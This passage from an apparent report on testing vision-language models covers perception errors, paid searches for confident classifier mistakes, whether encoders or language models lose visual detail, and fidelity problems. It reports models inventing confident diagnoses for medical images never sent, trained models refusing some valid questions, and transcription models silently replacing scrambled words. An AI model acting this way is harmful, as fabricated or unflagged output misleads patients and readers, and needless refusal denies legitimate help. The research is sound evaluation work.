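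When one of the 12 best models failed on any question in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four, and different models tended to fail on the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. Models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with only 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. The researchers had meant the four questions to differ only in surface details, but something about this one makes it hard for models.

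To find the causes of the errors, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, read a wrong answer for each question that a model had failed. It attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Labels from Gemini 4 Carbon gave a similar share, 72%, but people only spot-checked the labels. The five best models produced 9% of the wrong answers, so the 73% mostly describes weaker models. GPT-6.2 Astra was about as consistent on vision questions as on reasoning and language questions, where it scored 88.9%.

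Perception errors were also common in other 2026 tests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to visual perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. For 16% of the 2,876 questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models answered incorrectly in all three runs. Among counting questions, the share was 62%.

Extra reasoning helped little with pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for getting all 16 right from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. One likely reason is that longer reasoning can catch a slip in a calculation but can't restore a detail that the language model never received or used. Some tasks also require looking at a picture repeatedly. On 85 such questions in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), people averaged 96.1% and GPT-5.5, the best model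 tested, scored 10.6%.

People make mistakes on easy questions too. On the 136 original questions in Humanity's First Exam, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. The researchers had removed questions that many people missed and kept only questions that some model had missed. This filtering biased both scores. Before it, people did best on vision questions (84%) and worst on math and procedures (76%), while the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on math and procedures. Because people and models struggle with different kinds of questions, a person checking a model's work may look for mistakes in the wrong place.

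### Paying people to find confident errors

Kelly and colleagues wrote their own questions to find inputs that make a model fail. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost had already described paying people to find such inputs. The researchers tested two programs that help advertisers avoid certain web pages, one by flagging hate speech and the other by flagging adult content.

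Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a program is right about 95% of pages of either kind, reviewers who check random pages must read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it missed:

1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.05) = 20,000

They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the program had wrongly flagged. Uncertainty sampling finds errors faster but, as with the driving data, tends to miss those the program makes with high confidence.

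Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk one cent for every five pages they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page the program misjudged. The bonus was larger when the program was more confident in its wrong answer. Other people checked the submissions. In an early version, workers mostly sent harmless pages the program had flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers then made finding harmful pages the program had missed a separate task.

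They compared the submissions with a sample of pages spread evenly across the program's confidence levels. The table shows how many of the pages the program got wrong.

| Program | Pages from paid workers | Sample of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 25% | 16% |
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |

The program had been 100% confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors the workers found. The researchers also trained a new program on the pages the workers found, and it could distinguish offensive pages from harmless ones fairly well. They concluded that the errors were systematic, which would make them hidden slices. Some of the similarity among the errors may have come from workers who discovered one gap and submitted many similar pages.

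A search like this can prove that failures exist and help to describe them, but it can't measure how common they are. The 27% figure depends on how good the workers were at finding gaps, and the program's error rate on ordinary pages was much lower.

Gemini 4 Neon's single-try score on Humanity's First Exam is 96.8%, but its error rate on questions this simple is probably lower in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of their models had failed. Comparisons between models are more informative, since 16 of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. Even a perfect score would show only that a model no longer makes these particular mistakes.

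### Is the encoder or the language model to blame?

A wrong answer about a picture doesn't show whether the encoder lost the detail or the language model failed to use it. *See, Think, Use* (2026) points out that these two faults need different remedies, and that an auditor who can only send questions to a model has the same difficulty telling them apart as its developer does. Researchers with access to the model's internal numbers can train a simple program to read a fact from them, or check whether the encoder gives two similar objects similar numbers.

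In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) attributed these errors to the image encoder. They looked for pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without text, encodes very differently. For 150 such pairs, they wrote simple questions about the difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing would score 25%. Most of the models scored lower than that.

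Two open models that use CLIP tended to be weak on the same kinds of visual detail as CLIP itself, with a correlation above 0.7. That figure is imprecise because it is based on only nine kinds of detail.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Hidden in plain sight* (2025). In one task, the model must choose which of four dots in a second picture marks the same point as a dot in the first. To test the encoder alone, they picked the dot whose encoder output was closest to that of the first dot. To test the whole model, they asked it a multiple-choice question about the same pictures, then repeated the question with a blank picture. The table shows the results for models that use CLIP.

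| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point between two pictures | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Choose the closer of two objects | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Match an art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Find the different 3D object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

On most of these tasks, the whole model did little or no better with the picture than without it. The gap on the first task was even wider with DINOv2 as the encoder. The encoder scored 81.9% and the whole model scored 17.0%.

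Fu and colleagues then looked for the stage responsible. Their probes still worked on the connector's output and on most layers of the language model, so the information had not disappeared. Tuning the prompt helped only slightly. When they retrained one stage at a time, adjusting the same number of values in each, retraining the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. They concluded that the language model receives the information but doesn't use it.

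The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tong and colleagues chose pictures on which the encoder does badly and showed that its errors can carry through to the answer. Fu and colleagues showed that a good encoder isn't enough, using tasks on which encoders do well. Neither study can show what share of everyday errors each stage causes. They disagree mainly about the remedy. Tong and colleagues got better answers about visual details by adding DINOv2's features to CLIP's, but Fu and colleagues doubt that extra encoders will solve the main problem.

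Several studies from 2026 support Fu and colleagues. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested ten models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as a blue banana. The models represented the unusual color about as strongly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers a partial explanation, which is that models do best when they can match what is in the picture to a word and make poor use of details that have no name.

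*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) altered pictures and selected 83 cases in which one model's answer barely changed. For each of six models, a probe of the encoder could tell the altered pictures from the originals 72% to 79% of the time. These scores are limited evidence of what the encoders capture, because guessing would score 50% and an encoder can register that something has changed without registering the detail that matters. A trained probe can also pick up patterns that the model never uses. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) therefore recommends comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task.

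Other stages may still lose information. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) measures the loss at the connector by training a network to reconstruct the encoder's output from the connector's output. The patches that it reconstructs badly sometimes contain the detail that the question is about. But Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the encoder's output and found that the language model could largely make up for it. This is another case of entanglement, because the harm from a weak encoder depends on the language model that follows it.

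### Answers about pictures that nobody sent

A language model can also produce a plausible answer with no picture at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. One question was about the type of fracture in a chest X-ray. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time on average.

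The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images without providing any, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. It often named urgent conditions, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload fails, a patient could get such a diagnosis with no error message.

The rate varies with the questions and the instructions. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes a similar test in which Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 responses and declined to answer in the rest.

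Ordinary software could prevent the simplest case, a missing picture, by checking for an attachment before the model runs. That check wouldn't catch a blank picture or one of the wrong patient. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), open models given an unsuitable picture answered as if it supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases. Training reduced this sharply, but the trained models refused some valid questions. One model refused 3.5% to 25% of valid questions, depending on the training run.

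Answering without pictures also inflates test scores. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six popular tests without the pictures. Guessing explains part of this, since one test has only yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores about 50%. On the four-option questions of MMMU-Pro, where guessing would score 25%, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with pictures and 48% without. So nearly half of its advantage over guessing didn't depend on the pictures.

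The researchers then trained a small language model, which can't process images, on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it beat every leading vision-language model and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had learned patterns in how people write such questions, a shortcut even less related to the lungs than the metal tokens on Zech and colleagues' X-rays. Asadi and colleagues recommend running every test with and without the images and reporting the difference. Outside auditors can do this too, because the comparison requires no access to a model's internal numbers.

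### Documents that models silently correct

When a document contains an odd word, the language model may replace it with a more likely one, much as Whisper's decoder fills a pause with a likely sentence. Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon (2026) measured this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, using 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean text. They altered about 5% of the characters on each page, for example by turning "standard" into "sdanartd," printed the result clearly, and asked 15 systems to copy out the text. Because they made the changes themselves, they knew exactly what a faithful copy should contain.

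| System | Scrambled English words changed back to the original |
|---|---|
| Tesseract and docTR, traditional text recognition | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.4% |
| olmOCR-2-7B, specialized for documents | 58.6% |

A test with clean text can't detect this behavior, because the most likely word is nearly always the correct one. Even on the altered pages, olmOCR's overall word error rate rose by only 3.4 percentage points, since most words were intact. Gemini 3 Flash's result shows that a general vision-language model can avoid the problem. Lee and colleagues didn't test the largest models, so the table doesn't show how common the problem is among them.

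The alterations also caused errors on the words around them. With scrambled words on the page, Qwen3-VL-4B made 7.3 times as many errors on the unaltered words as it did on a clean page. An auditor who checked only the altered words would miss these errors.

Correcting a typo is often helpful, but the exact characters may matter in a contract or a medical record, and the reader can't tell which words the model has changed. The corrections are also inconsistent. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test on historical documents from Uruguay in which one model corrected "avejas" (a misspelling of *abejas*, bees) but left the misspelling "permamentes" unchanged. The traditional program docTR kept the original spellings, though it misread some letters.
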